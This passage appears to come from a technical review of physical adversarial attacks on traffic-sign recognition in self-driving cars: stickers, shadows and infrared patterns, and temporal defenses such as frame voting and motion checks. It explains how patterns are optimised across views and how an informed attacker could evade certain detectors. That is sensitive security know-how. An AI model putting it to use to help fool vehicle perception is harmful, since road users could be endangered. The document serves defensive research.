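Suppose pattern A lowers the network's confidence in the correct label to 1% at 5 m but leaves it at 95% at 15 m and 30 m. Pattern B lowers it to 20%, 20% and 25% at the same distances. Optimizing only for the view from 5 m selects A. Optimizing for the average over all three distances selects B, which leaves an average of 22% for the correct label, compared with 64% for A. If the rest of the confidence goes to the attacker's label, B fools the network at all three distances.

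The result depends on which views the attacker samples. A pattern optimised for signs between 100 and 200 pixels wide may not work at 44 pixels, and simulated drives have since been used to test patterns optimised for the sizes seen in a real approach. A pattern with a low average loss can still fail in some views. If those failures all lie in one range of distances, a vote over recent frames would recover the correct sign there.

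Athalye and colleagues produced flat images and solid objects that fooled classifiers from a wide range of viewpoints. This answered the question Lu and colleagues had raised, at least for classifiers, by showing that one pattern can be adversarial under most viewing conditions. Greater robustness made the alterations more visible. Lu's team discussed two early demonstrations by OpenAI and found that a cat picture that fooled a network at several sizes showed only some blurring of the fur, whereas one that also withstood rotation had obvious artefacts.

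### Stickers that fooled a classifier but not a detector

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, using a layout computed by the robust physical perturbations method described earlier. The target classifier classified the altered sign as the one the attackers had chosen in 100% of the laboratory images and 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car. It classified the unaltered sign correctly in every frame.

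A majority vote over all of those drive-by frames would have returned the attackers' label, because the classifier gave that label to far more than half of them. This holds whether or not the errors were independent across frames. If the 15% of frames in which the attack failed were scattered at random, a vote over five frames would also have been wrong about 97% of the time.

Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) that cars don't use classifiers. They ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the photos and videos of the altered signs. Both found the stop sign in every photo. In the videos, they detected the altered signs about as well as real ones, whether the attackers had used stickers or a full-size poster. Faster R-CNN reliably found even small and distant signs, while YOLO was less reliable on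 them. The team gave no percentages because they considered the difference too obvious to need statistics.

They attributed the discrepancy to how the classifier received its images. Eykholt's team had cropped each frame to the sign and resized the crop to 32 × 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance and viewing angle. A detector has to find the sign first, and it rarely places the box exactly, so the pattern has to work despite appearing in a slightly different position each time. A detector also receives the sign's surroundings and more of its detail. YOLO divided a 448-pixel image into a 7 × 7 grid, so a single cell covered 64 × 64 pixels.

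The sign in our example is more than 32 pixels wide throughout the approach, so resizing shrinks it to the same size in every frame. The classifier's inputs are therefore more alike than the camera's frames, and its errors are more likely to occur together.

But real systems have this weakness too, not just the experiment. Edge-TSR, described earlier, classifies cropped signs, although Lu and colleagues wrote that modern detection systems do not use close cropping. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) consider such two-stage designs better suited to large numbers of sign classes. In these systems, a sticker can fool the classifier without disturbing detection or tracking. The box shifts are still an obstacle, but an attacker can include them among the sampled transformations.

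Lu's team also doubted on theoretical grounds that one pattern could work over a range of distances and two viewing angles. The network's errors would have to be consistent across neighbouring views, and the team saw no reason why they should be. One possible reason is that training on many views of the same object teaches the network to treat those views alike, even when it is wrong, but the team considered this unproven. They claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical sign, not that detectors were immune.

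Within a year, ShapeShifter, an attack published in 2018, made Faster R-CNN take printed stop signs for other objects. Faster R-CNN first proposes many boxes that may contain an object and then classifies each one. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes the approach ShapeShifter used, an extension of expectation over transformation that also averages over these proposals so that the pattern works wherever the box falls. This addresses the objection about shifted boxes.

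Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing isn't Believing*, addressed distance by nesting two patterns, one for near views and one for far views. From far away, the inner pattern covers too few pixels to matter, so the attack relies on the outer one. Up close, the camera resolves the inner pattern. A single sign can therefore carry both the fine and the coarse structure that Lu's team had seen only in separate patterns. Zhao's team also drove past their patterns at 6 and 30 km/h. At 20 frames per second, a car records a frame every 8 cm at 6 km/h and every 42 cm at 30 km/h, so the slow drive yields five times as many frames, but they show nearly the same views.

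These results come from networks of the middle of the last decade. The attacks' success rates do not carry over to current networks, as researchers found when they re-measured several of the older attacks on production cars. The method of averaging over views has lasted, and nearly every later attack on signs uses it in some form.

### Edge patches and simulated shadows

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, placed their pattern in a narrow band along the edge of the sign, where drivers are less likely to notice it. They optimized the pattern to lower the classifier's average score for the correct label over a set of random views. Other terms in the objective keep the pattern's colours and texture close to the sign's.

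The physical test used separate phone photos of A4 prints, taken from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, head-on and at 15° to either side. The team cropped the photos before classification. The classifier used to compute the patterns misclassified 78.3% of the photos, and three other classifiers misclassified 43.3%, 46.7% and 51.7%. All four classified the corresponding clean photos correctly, a much better baseline than in the 2017 experiment. The attack's success rate was similar at all angles but fell with distance.

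That decline matters because even the longest test distance corresponds to a real sign only about 5 m away. The band is about 4% as wide as the image of the sign, so at 45 m, where the sign measures 44 pixels, the band would be less than two pixels wide. Ji and colleagues suggest that the small prints lowered image quality and so weakened the attack. If so, a full-size sign would do better at the same distance, but the attack would still have to work over the other 40 m.

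A transfer rate near 50% also does not show whether half the altered signs fool the network from every position or every sign fools it from half of the positions. Voting across frames could not help with signs that fool the network from every position.

MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, used recordings from a German benchmark, each with 30 frames of one sign as a car approached it. They digitally added a shadow to every frame, keeping its shape and darkness the same throughout the sequence. A search program tried different shapes and darkness levels to find a shadow that made the classifier misread as many frames as possible and also drew a second network's attention away from the important parts of the sign. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misread at least a set number of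 the 30 frames.

| Frames misread, out of 30 | Triangular shadow | Four-sided shadow |
|---|---|---|
| At least 17 | 84.2% of sequences | 87.5% |
| At least 27 | 64.2% | 68.3% |
| At least 29 | 52.3% | 56.9% |

Without a shadow, the classifier was right 97.3% of the time. The first row applies to a majority vote, and the last is close to requiring every frame to agree. Requiring near-unanimity instead of a majority would therefore have stopped about a third of the successful attacks. The first row somewhat overstates the risk to a vote that picks the most common label, because it counts all wrong labels together. If 17 wrong frames split between two labels, the correct label can still win with 13.

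These figures are hard to apply to a road for two reasons. First, the team searched for a shadow on the same 30 frames it used to count the errors, and stopped as soon as it reached the required number. This shows that a suitable shadow exists for most recordings, but an attacker would have to find one before the car arrives. Second, the shadow grows from frame to frame, in the team's example from 60% to 100% of its full size, even though the frames were cropped and resized to keep the sign the same size. A shadow on a real sign would stay the same size relative to the sign. The study included no physical test.

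### Infrared patterns filmed from a moving car

The two most informative recordings come from attacks with infrared light, which is invisible to people but detectable by many camera sensors. Both attacks work only on cameras without an infrared filter. Zimmer and colleagues projected patterns onto signs and first tested ten of them from each of several fixed positions. The camera stood 4 to 9 m in front of the sign and 1.5 to 2.5 m to the side, at viewing angles between 10° and 27°. Success rates were above 90% at most positions but much lower at some. For attacks meant to make a speed limit look higher, success fell to 50% at 5 m in front and 2.5 m to the side, and to 60% at 8 m in front and 1.5 m to the side.

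They then filmed continuous drives towards the sign from 30 m away and counted the frames in which the attack had its intended effect.

| Aim of the attack | 10 km/h | 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Make a speed limit look lower | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Make a speed limit look higher | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Make a stop sign look like a speed limit | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Cause any wrong reading | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign | 79.8% | 85.7% |

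At these rates, a vote over all the frames of a drive would fail in every misclassification scenario, at least where the wrong labels agree. In one 163-frame video, the attack failed in only one frame. Zimmer and colleagues conclude that defenses based on consistency over time will have a limited effect. This inference from the frame counts is convincing for label voting, but they could not run the published defenses to test it, because the code was unavailable or could not handle new attacks.

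The outcome is less certain for hiding attacks because it depends on the tracker's thresholds. If a sign stays hidden in 79.8% of frames and the misses are independent, a tracker that needs four detections in a row never creates a track in about 91% of 73-frame approaches. For a tracker that needs only three, the figure is about 63%. Both figures would be lower if the detections came in blocks, since four in a row are enough for either tracker.

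In the table, the success rate for causing any wrong reading is lower than the rate for causing a particular one, though it should be easier to achieve. The team attributes such fluctuations to small differences in the driving path and to the tests running over several hours. If so, conditions that affect a whole drive can move the success rate by ten percentage points or more. Ambient light is another such condition. In the team's computer simulations on German signs, success at lowering a speed limit fell from 96% in near-darkness (10 lux) to 41% at 4,000 lux and 5% at 5,000 lux, and sunlight is brighter still. The light is the same in every frame of an approach, so the attack tends to work in nearly all of them or in hardly any.

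*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve networks against a different infrared attack, a display in front of the sign. The team filmed 30-second videos from fixed distances of 5, 10, 15 and 20 m. The table gives the share of misread frames for a display 30 cm across showing a plain circle. The team had chosen the display's position using the first two networks.

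| Network and sign | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, stop sign | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ConvNeXt small, stop sign | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, 30 km/h sign | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| ConvNeXt small, 30 km/h sign | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLO11, stop sign | 0% | 44% | 100% | 100% |
| Faster R-CNN, stop sign | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With one exception at 20 m, the attack stays as strong or gets stronger as the camera moves away, so a rolling vote would begin with many wrong frames. Lu and colleagues had argued that the vote would begin with many correct frames, because they expected attacks to be weaker at a distance.

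Suppose an attack succeeds in every frame beyond 10 m and in none closer, and the detector finds the sign in every frame. Our car then misreads the sign in about 62 frames and reads it correctly in the last 11. A vote over the whole approach stays wrong to the end. A vote over the last five frames switches to the correct sign after three correct readings, when the car is about 8 m, or three quarters of a second, from the sign. Spatial memory that stored the first confirmed reading would keep the wrong one until the car had passed. The five-frame vote works best of the three here, although its answer may come too late to be useful.

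The same team also filmed five drives in an indoor car park, with a smaller display on a 30 km/h sign. Each drive started 30 m from the sign and went no faster than 10 km/h.

| Network | Lowest share of frames misread | Highest share | Drives with more than half misread |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt small | 79% | 86% | 5 of 5 |
| ConvNeXt base | 23% | 60% | 1 of 5 |
| ResNet-50 | 28% | 64% | 2 of 5 |
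| ResNet-152 | 72% | 93% | 5 of 5 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 74% | 98% | 5 of 5 |
| VGG-16 | 59% | 75% | 5 of 5 |
| ViT-32 | 73% | 95% | 5 of 5 |

More than half the frames were wrong in 28 of the 35 combinations of drive and network. As with the shadows, a frame counts as wrong whichever incorrect label it gets, so label voting would have failed in at most 28 combinations. The network made a large difference. With ConvNeXt base, the majority label would have been correct in four of the five drives, while with ConvNeXt small, voting might have failed in all five.

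Because the drives are repeats under the same conditions, they also give a rough estimate of ρ, the correlation between errors in different frames. The published percentages are consistent with recordings of about 40 to 110 frames. If errors were independent, ResNet-50's share of misread frames would vary by about 6 percentage points from drive to drive. It varied by about 16, which implies a ρ of about 0.08. At that value, even a very long recording provides no more information than about 12 independent frames. The same calculation gives a ρ of about 0.06 for ConvNeXt base. Five drives are too few for a precise figure. The correlation is probably higher on public roads, because weather and daylight change there but not in an indoor car park.

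The attack works only at dusk or in darkness, because the camera's exposure has to be long enough to capture the whole pattern. In the team's test, an infrared filter on the same camera removed the effect completely. Neither limit depends on voting, and a car with such a filter could resist this attack without consistency over time.

### Optimising a pattern for steady success

The attacks so far are optimised for average success. *MotionPatch*, by Wang, Long and colleagues (2026), also optimises for success in consecutive frames. It hides pedestrians, not traffic signs, with a pattern on their clothes. The researchers optimise this pattern on simulated people walking through computer reconstructions of real driving scenes, and they also report physical experiments.

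The first part of the objective is the detector's confidence that it sees the person, which the attack tries to lower in all frames. The added part looks at each pair of neighbouring frames and penalises the difference between their two scores:

continuity loss = average over neighbouring frames of (higher score − lower score)

During optimisation, the program treats the lower score as fixed, so it can reduce the difference only by lowering the higher one. Suppose the confidences in four frames are 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Their average is 0.35, and the continuity loss is 0.6 divided by three pairs, or 0.2. Four frames at a steady 0.35 have the same average but no continuity loss. If the detector reports a person when the confidence is above 0.5, it finds the person once in the first sequence and never in the second. A steady 0.9 would also have no continuity loss, so the attack needs to reduce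 both the average confidence and the continuity loss.

This term is not specific to people, so an attacker could also use it to hide a sign by preventing the short runs of detections that create a track. That would be an adaptive attack on the hit count, and it would weaken any defense that relies on attacks flickering. It is unclear whether this would work on a real sign, because the camera's resolution and the road's lighting limit how steady the term can make a pattern.

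### From recorded frames to a car's decision

A recording can show that an error persists across frames for one network. With 162 of 163 frames misread, no rule based on the labels alone could have recovered the sign, whatever the tracker or window. Lower error rates are harder to interpret because papers usually publish only the share of misread frames, not their order. Publishing the sequence of labels and confidences would let others test every rule on the same drive without extra work.

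Most of the recordings also leave out sign detection. Ji's team cropped their photos, MohajerAnsari's team used the benchmark's own boxes, and Zimmer's team calculated their drive-by rates over cropped frames. In a car, the detector will miss the sign in some frames, especially distant ones. These misses could help the car if they remove distant frames in which the attack works, or harm it if they leave too few frames to confirm a reading.

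The infrared drives started 30 m from the sign and did not exceed 30 km/h, while our car drives at 40 km/h and can start detecting at up to 45 m. Over the same distance, a faster car gets fewer frames and more motion blur. The blur may spoil a fine pattern, but it also makes the real sign harder to read.

None of these recordings include the software of a production car, which has its own networks and thresholds, and possibly a stored map and a memory for signs. Kühr and colleagues chose to evaluate only the network's output, because planning and control differ so much between cars that the same misreading can have different consequences in each.

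## Temporal defenses tested on recorded video

Besides label voting, published defenses use the sequence of frames in two ways. Alarm voting runs a tampering detector on every frame and warns the car if the detector flags enough of them. Motion checks compare how an object moves through the image with how objects of its reported class normally move. Researchers have tested all three defenses on recorded video, but only some of the tests used traffic signs, and few included an attacker who knew about the defense.

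### Voting on sign labels

Label voting works well against ordinary image faults. In their study of "uncertainty wrappers", Groß and colleagues tested it on 392 of the German sign recordings described earlier, each in 28 versions with different simulated faults. They cut every version to ten successive frames and, after each frame, chose the most common label so far, breaking ties in favor of the more recent label. The vote therefore always matched the latest single reading in the first two frames, but from the third frame on it was more accurate. Averaged over the ten frames, voting lowered the error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. By the tenth frame, the error rate with voting was 3.69% and still falling.

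The wrapper is a second model that estimates how likely the voted label is to be wrong. Its inputs include visible problems such as rain and darkness, the share of frames that agree with the vote, and the number of different labels so far. In 65.9% of cases, it could put the chance of an error at no more than 0.72%, with 99.9% statistical confidence. Multiplying the error chances of the individual frames, as if they were independent, made the estimates far too optimistic. For example, ten frames with an 8% chance of error each would give a combined chance of about one in 100 billion.

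The wrapper's guarantee covers only conditions like those in its calibration data, which contained no attacks. If a sticker produced the same wrong label in every frame, the wrapper would probably report a low chance of error because the frames agreed.

Videos recorded by Kaur and colleagues show how steady such errors can be. The team used the robust physical perturbations method to put stickers on American signs, and filmed clean and altered signs with a phone at 30 frames per second. The table gives the share of frames that a small classifier trained on American signs identified correctly.

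| Sign | Label the stickers aimed for | Correct without stickers | Correct with stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Speed limit 35 | 93.8% | 1.6% |
| Speed limit 35 | Turn right | 93.8% | 0.5% |
| Yield | Speed limit 35 | 99.2% | 22.3% |

A label vote would almost always have chosen the wrong label for the stop and speed limit signs, if most of the wrong frames carried the label the attackers wanted. It would have had a slightly better chance on the yield sign. If that sign's correct frames were scattered independently, a vote over 11 frames would still have been right only about 2% of the time. If they came mostly from one or two videos, the vote would have been right in those videos and wrong in the others.

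A sudden change of label can be a useful warning even when a majority vote would choose the wrong label. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a driving agent, HUDSON, that passes seven frames of detections to a language model. In one case study, the first three frames showed a stop sign, and from the fourth frame on the attacker changed its label to a speed limit. The agent treated the change as an inconsistency and slowed down. A majority vote over the same frames would have chosen the speed limit by four to three. But the agent had three clean frames to compare with, and it would have none if a sticker worked from the first detection on.

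Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2026), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combined label voting with several other defenses and a second camera. They collected 500 driving recordings from three public datasets and roads in Texas, and kept 100 for testing. Their system first reduces the colour depth of the images and smooths out fine noise. It then softens the detector's confidence values and, for each frame, uses the camera whose detections are less uncertain. Finally, it takes a vote over five to seven frames, giving more weight to those with high contrast, sharpness and confidence.

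The system roughly halved the attack success rate, from 37.4% to 18.2%. Despite its name, this rate is the share of signs and lights that the system missed or mislabelled under simulated rain, glare and dirt as well as under digital attacks. An earlier version by Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025) lists what each step contributed. Voting, the last step, lowered the rate from 23.6% to 18.2%, which was the largest single improvement but only 28% of the total reduction. The system still failed more often on traffic signs (22.3%) than on traffic lights (14.1%).

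Two design choices could help an attacker. A sharp, high-contrast sticker gives its frames more weight in the vote, and frames in which the detector's average confidence is high count double. The choice of camera also favours the more confident output, even if that output is wrong. Both steps make sense against blur and glare, which tend to lower confidence, but a pattern computed by an attacker can raise it.

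The team's figures are best treated as approximate because the two versions of the work disagree on whether the recordings last 1 second or 15 seconds, and the later version gives two different figures, 12.0% and 24.1%, for the share of highway errors it attributes to the voting delay. Neither version gives a false alarm rate, because the system corrects labels instead of raising alarms. The only physical test used printed signs in 15 scenarios with rain, glare, dirt and objects covering part of the sign. It did not include computed adversarial patterns.

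### Voting on the alarms of a tampering detector

Alarm voting can succeed on frames where label voting fails, because it depends on the accuracy of the tampering detector instead of the classifier. VisionGuard\*, the system that Kaur and colleagues tested on their videos, relies on the observation that changing the brightness usually affects how a stickered sign is read more than how a clean one is read. It processes each frame in four steps.

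First, the classifier assigns a probability to every sign class. Second, the program brightens the frame and runs the classifier again. Third, it measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(g, g′) = Σ g(c) × ln(g(c) / g′(c)), summed over all classes c

Here g(c) is the probability of class c before brightening and g′(c) is the probability afterwards. The result depends on which set of probabilities comes first, so the program calculates it both ways and keeps the smaller value. Fourth, the program raises an alarm for the frame if that value exceeds a threshold.

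Suppose the classifier gives a stickered stop sign a 90% probability of being a speed limit sign and a 10% probability of being a stop sign. After brightening, the probabilities are 30% and 70%. The two divergences are 0.79 and 1.03, and the smaller is well above the team's threshold of 0.43. For a clean stop sign whose probability falls from 95% to 85%, the smaller divergence is 0.05, so the defense raises no alarm.

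The final decision is a sliding majority vote over the alarms from the current frame and the last T frames that contained the sign. As printed, the formula sums the alarms over T + 1 frames but divides by T, so when T = 10, five alarms in eleven frames are enough to pass the vote.

The team chose the detector's threshold using AdvNet, a collection of photos of clean and stickered signs. At 0.43, the detector caught 80% of the altered signs and raised false alarms on 19% of the clean ones. The signs in the videos carried the same kind of stickers, so the threshold was already tuned to that type of attack.

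The next table gives the share of video frames that VisionGuard\* judged correctly. For clean signs, the remainder is the false alarm rate.

| Sign | Single frame | T = 3 | T = 10 | T = 30 | All past frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean stop | 87.4% | 89.0% | 88.6% | 90.4% | 93.0% |
| Clean speed limit | 85.4% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 95.8% | 98.6% |
| Clean yield | 92.6% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
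| Altered stop | 97.3% | 98.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Altered speed limit | 95.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| Altered yield | 86.3% | 88.5% | 89.8% | 90.2% | 83.3% |

Voting usually helped, but far less than it would have if errors had been independent across frames. For the clean stop sign, the false alarm rate fell only from 12.6% in single frames to 11.4% at T = 10. With independent errors, it would have fallen below 1%, so the Hoeffding bound from the same paper cannot be used to predict error rates in these videos.

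For the altered yield sign, voting over the longest window was less accurate than not voting. The published averages look like means over six altered videos per sign. If so, 83.3% would fit the vote being right throughout five videos and wrong throughout the sixth. A vote over all past frames never discards early mistakes, so if the detector misses the stickers at the start of a video, the vote may stay wrong until the end. With T = 30, the vote would have been right in at least 41% of that sixth video's frames.

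Kaur's team also applied the same vote to two other tampering detectors. One smooths the image, by an amount that depends on how much detail it contains, and raises an alarm if the label changes. Its designers built it for digital noise, and it detected tampering in only 34% of single frames of the altered speed limit sign. Voting over all past frames reduced this to 11.2%. The other detector compares the network's internal activity with its activity on training images. On the altered yield sign, its detection rate stayed between 33% and 34% at every window length, which would be consistent with judging two videos in six correctly throughout. Voting on alarms, like voting on labels, lowers accuracy when most frames are judged wrongly.

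A second classifier, trained on German signs, gave a more favourable result for the stop sign. VisionGuard\* recognised 77.2% of single altered frames, and a vote over all past frames raised this to 97.2%. The vote also raised accuracy on clean frames from 85.8% to 93.0%.

These results are hard to transfer to a road because the camera moved slowly. The videos lasted 12 seconds on average and began about 15 m from the sign, which implies a walking pace of at most 4.5 km/h. At that pace, thirty frames cover little more than a metre. Our car drives the same 15 m in 1.3 seconds and records about 27 frames, so it would pass the sign before filling a 30-frame window that started at that distance. Its frames would also differ more from one another, which could make the errors less correlated.

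The team also assumed perfect tracking. Every video contained a single sign, and a separate detector picked out the frames where it was visible. On a real road, a tracker that mixed up two signs on the same post would combine alarms from different objects. Computing time is a smaller concern, since the brightness test took 18 milliseconds per image and the vote took about 0.01 milliseconds.

An alarm can flag a reading of "speed limit 35" as suspect, but it also does not identify the sign as a stop sign. The car needs another source, such as a map, or a cautious default such as slowing down. With the longest window, a clean stop sign still raised an alarm in 7% of frames, so such a default would sometimes slow the car for no reason.

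*Weighted Average Precision* (2020) proposes an alarm rule that counts an attack only if it lasts longer than the tracker's reserved age, R. The rule suits attacks that hide a sign the car is already tracking, but a false sign needs only H frames to create a track. With the Autoware.AI values, H is three, so a false sign could create a track and vanish before the rule counted it as an attack. The researchers tested the rule on driving videos with digitally altered frames inserted, not on signs with stickers.

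A tampering detector can also learn what normal change between frames looks like. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) trained one on pairs of successive frames from three cameras. They simulated attacks with blur, electronic interference and inserted ghost objects, but not with altered signs.

### Voting with images from earlier years

Adding more frames from the same approach helps little because most of them show the same sticker. Etim (2024), in *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification*, avoids this by using pictures taken before the attack. The car uses its position to find three older Google Street View images of the sign, classifies them along with the current image, and takes the majority label. It can download and classify the old images before it reaches the sign, so this adds almost no delay.

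The test used Street View images of five American signs: stop, pedestrian crossing, yield, merge and turn right. A search program placed a digital shadow on the newest image of each sign, and the classifier misread all five with confidences between 78% and 94%. It read all 15 older images correctly, so the vote restored the right label every time. A classifier trained on shadowed signs read only two of the five shadowed images correctly. Five signs is a very small sample, so the vote's true failure rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence.

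The result also follows from the voting rule. If the three old images agree, the one new image cannot change the outcome, so the car in effect looks up what the sign used to show and ignores the current camera image.

Voting with stored images is a problem when the authorities lawfully change a sign. If they lower a limit from 45 to 25, three old images outvote the correct current reading, and the car keeps the old limit. Once one of the three stored images shows the new sign, the vote is tied at two each, so the new limit wins only after a second update. The stored images in the test were often about a year apart, and two images of the stop sign were almost three years apart, so the car could use the wrong limit for a long time.

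Etim suggests issuing a warning when a sign's current label differs from its earlier ones, but acknowledges that the sign may have been lawfully changed. A newly installed sign would also trigger a warning because it has no history, as presumably would temporary signs at roadworks. The study did not measure how often such false alarms would occur, and it included no sign that had changed.

The method assumes that the attacker cannot alter the stored images or the car's position signal. Under that assumption, even an attacker who knows the defense cannot gain much by improving the sticker. The attacker could still leave a sticker in place until a mapping car photographs it, or choose a sign with few stored images. In the archive-based scheme, an altered sign that stayed up through two updates would have half the votes, and the current image would give it a majority.

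### Checking whether an object moves like its label

Motion checks use the tracker's boxes as evidence separate from the object's appearance. *That Person Moves Like A Car* (Man, Muller and colleagues, 2023) presents PercepGuard, which predicts an object's class from its boxes alone. It does this with a recurrent neural network, which processes a sequence step by step. If the detector reports a pedestrian but the boxes change like those of a car, PercepGuard raises an alarm.

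PercepGuard detected 99% of attacks with a 5% false alarm rate, even though the attackers in this test knew about the defense. The system also used context such as the car's own speed, which made it much harder to produce a believable false track. In physical experiments with patterns on displays and from projectors, it detected 96% of the attacks on average.

PercepGuard performed worse in a test by other researchers. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports that it reached an F1 score of 0.781 on 147 sequences in which a pattern made a detector mistake cars for pedestrians. The F1 score combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are correct. A detector that caught 99% of attacks and raised false alarms on 5% of clean sequences would score about 0.97 on equal numbers of attacked and clean sequences. The test used new attack sequences, so differences in how the two teams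 constructed their attacks may explain part of the gap.

The method has a more basic limitation with misread traffic signs. All signs stand still, so a stop sign and a speed limit sign of the same size on the same post produce the same sequence of boxes. Their outlines may differ slightly, but stickers do not change the outline. An attacker who causes one sign to be misread as another therefore creates no conflict between motion and label, so the 99% detection rate does not apply here.

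A motion check could still expose some appearing attacks. If the car knows how far it has driven between two frames, the pinhole relation gives the distance to a stationary object:

distance = metres driven × earlier width / (later width − earlier width)

Suppose the bounding box of a detected sign widens from 80 to 100 pixels while the car drives 5 m. The sign must then be 20 m away, where 100 pixels correspond to a plausible real width of 0.75 m. If the sign is a picture on the back of a lorry moving at the same speed as the car, the box does not grow, whereas a stationary sign's box would. The check would also reject an image of the wrong size, but not a full-size false sign on a post.

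PhySense, by Yu, Li and colleagues (2024), considers an object's texture, physical size, behaviour (such as turning right) and interactions (such as one car following another), as well as its motion. A statistical model represents the objects as points in a network and their interactions as links, then finds the set of labels that best fits the whole scene. On two public driving datasets and simulator recordings, the team reports over 99% detection and an average of 98% correct labels after correction. Results were similar during 8.6 hours of driving with a Tesla Model 3, but slightly worse when other objects blocked the view.

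Texture and size might help with signs where motion cannot, although stickers change the texture directly. On their project page, Yu and colleagues do not give separate results for signs.

*Physics-Aware Spatiotemporal Consistency for Transferable Defense of Autonomous Driving Perception* (2026) describes a trajectory–appearance defense in which one part of a neural network predicts an object's class from its appearance and another predicts it from its position, size, speed and acceleration. The system adds the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two predictions in both directions. If the total exceeds 0.2, it replaces the appearance-based label with the motion-based one.

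The researchers chose this threshold to keep false alarms below 5%. They tested the defense on three public driving datasets with simulated patches and projections on bicycles, buses, pedestrians, cars and trucks. On one dataset, nuScenes, it restored the correct label for 92.1% of misread objects, compared with 86.5% for what appears to be PhySense. With small projected patterns, the rates were 83.5% and 72.8%. Both PhySense figures are well below the average its developers reported, probably because the attacks differed.

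The defense separated attacks from normal behaviour best for buses and trucks, which move steadily, and less well for bicycles and pedestrians. Traffic signs were not among the five classes, and adding them would not be simple because the defense labels objects by their motion, which does not differ between signs. Even if the system detected that a stop sign's appearance was suspicious, it could at most label the object "some kind of sign".

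### Attackers who know the defense

In reported tests, temporal defenses usually perform worse when the attacker takes them into account. The 2026 researchers tested the trajectory–appearance defense against an attacker who knew the full design and weights of both the detector and the defense but had no control over the tracker. On nuScenes, the defense restored 92.1% of labels against an ordinary attack. That rate fell to 78.6% when the attacker only smoothed the changes in the boxes from frame to frame, and to 72.5% when the attacker suppressed small, rapid movements of the boxes. The most effective of the three strategies optimised the pattern both to fool the detector and to make the two predictions agree, which lowered the rate to 72.4%.

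PercepGuard did much better against informed attackers in its own tests, but a different attack later defeated it. *FlyTrap* (2025), which targets systems that follow an object by camera, reports that PercepGuard detected only 2.8% of the attacks with one version of its pattern. This is below the 5% false alarm rate in PercepGuard's original tests, so an alarm was almost useless for telling whether there was an attack. FlyTrap's videos showed single tracked objects, not traffic signs, and were simpler than the driving scenes in the original tests.

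The two-camera system is the only one of these defenses that votes over several frames and was tested against an informed attack on traffic signs. Joshi and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew every part of the system. One attack averaged its calculations over the effects of the image filters and the softened confidence values. Another optimised a single pattern over windows of seven frames, the longest window the vote uses. Against the first attack, the defense lowered the success rate from 42.1% to 26.4%, still above the 18.2% in the standard test. The attacks changed recorded images digitally, and an attacker at the roadside would have to reproduce those changes on a physical sign.

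Kaur and colleagues did not test VisionGuard\* against an attacker who knows how it works. In one obvious attack, the attacker could use expectation over transformation, include the detector's own brightness change among the random views, and optimise the stickers to produce the same wrong label before and after that change. The two sets of probabilities would then be nearly identical, so the detector would not flag the sign, and a majority vote over any window would classify it as clean. The stickers might have to be larger or more visible to meet this extra condition, and only a physical test could show how much harder that makes the attack.

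## Simulated drives with tracking, planning and braking

A hiding attack on a stop sign succeeds at system level only if the car fails to stop, and recorded video cannot show whether it would. In a closed-loop simulation, a tracker, a planner and a speed controller act on the detections, and the car's movement determines what the camera records next. Wang and colleagues were the first to measure hiding attacks on stop signs this way. The attacks looked strong when evaluated frame by frame, but none made the simulated car fail to stop.

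### High per-frame success and no missed stops

Wang's team chose the most effective published attack on each of four detectors. They used robust physical perturbations (RP2) against YOLOv2; SIB, the nested near-and-far pattern from *Seeing isn't Believing*, against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3; and FTE, a 2022 attack, against YOLOv5 and YOLOv3. None of the original teams supplied code, so Wang's team rebuilt RP2 and FTE and printed sign images that SIB's creators had shared. The rebuilt RP2 hid the sign in 61.0% of frames within 30 feet, close to the 63.5% in the original work.

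The researchers printed the signs at full size, filmed them in nine distance bands between 45 m and 4 m, and calculated each band's detection rate from at least 400 frames. The SVL simulator supplies the sign's true position at every moment. For each simulated frame, the test program either passes this position to the tracker as a detection or drops it at random. If an attack hid the sign in 60% of the filmed frames in a band, the program drops each detection in that band with a probability of 60%.

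The rest of the simulated car consisted of a Kalman filter tracker, the lane-following planner from Baidu Apollo and a speed controller of the type used in OpenPilot, a driver assistance system. The car approached the sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph, ten times at each speed, from varying starting positions. A run counted as a violation if the car passed the stop line.

The next table compares the share of frames in which each detector missed the altered sign with the share for an unaltered one. Wang and colleagues published the averages for altered signs. The averages for unaltered signs were calculated the same way from their detection rates, with equal weight for every distance band.

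| Detector and attack | Unaltered sign missed | Altered sign missed | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2, RP2 | 66.4% | 71.2% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, SIB | 44.5% | 53.1% | 0% |
| YOLOv3, FTE | 44.5% | 53.3% | 0% |
| YOLOv5, FTE | 26.0% | 41.0% | 0% |
| Faster R-CNN, SIB | 0% | 5.2% | 0% |

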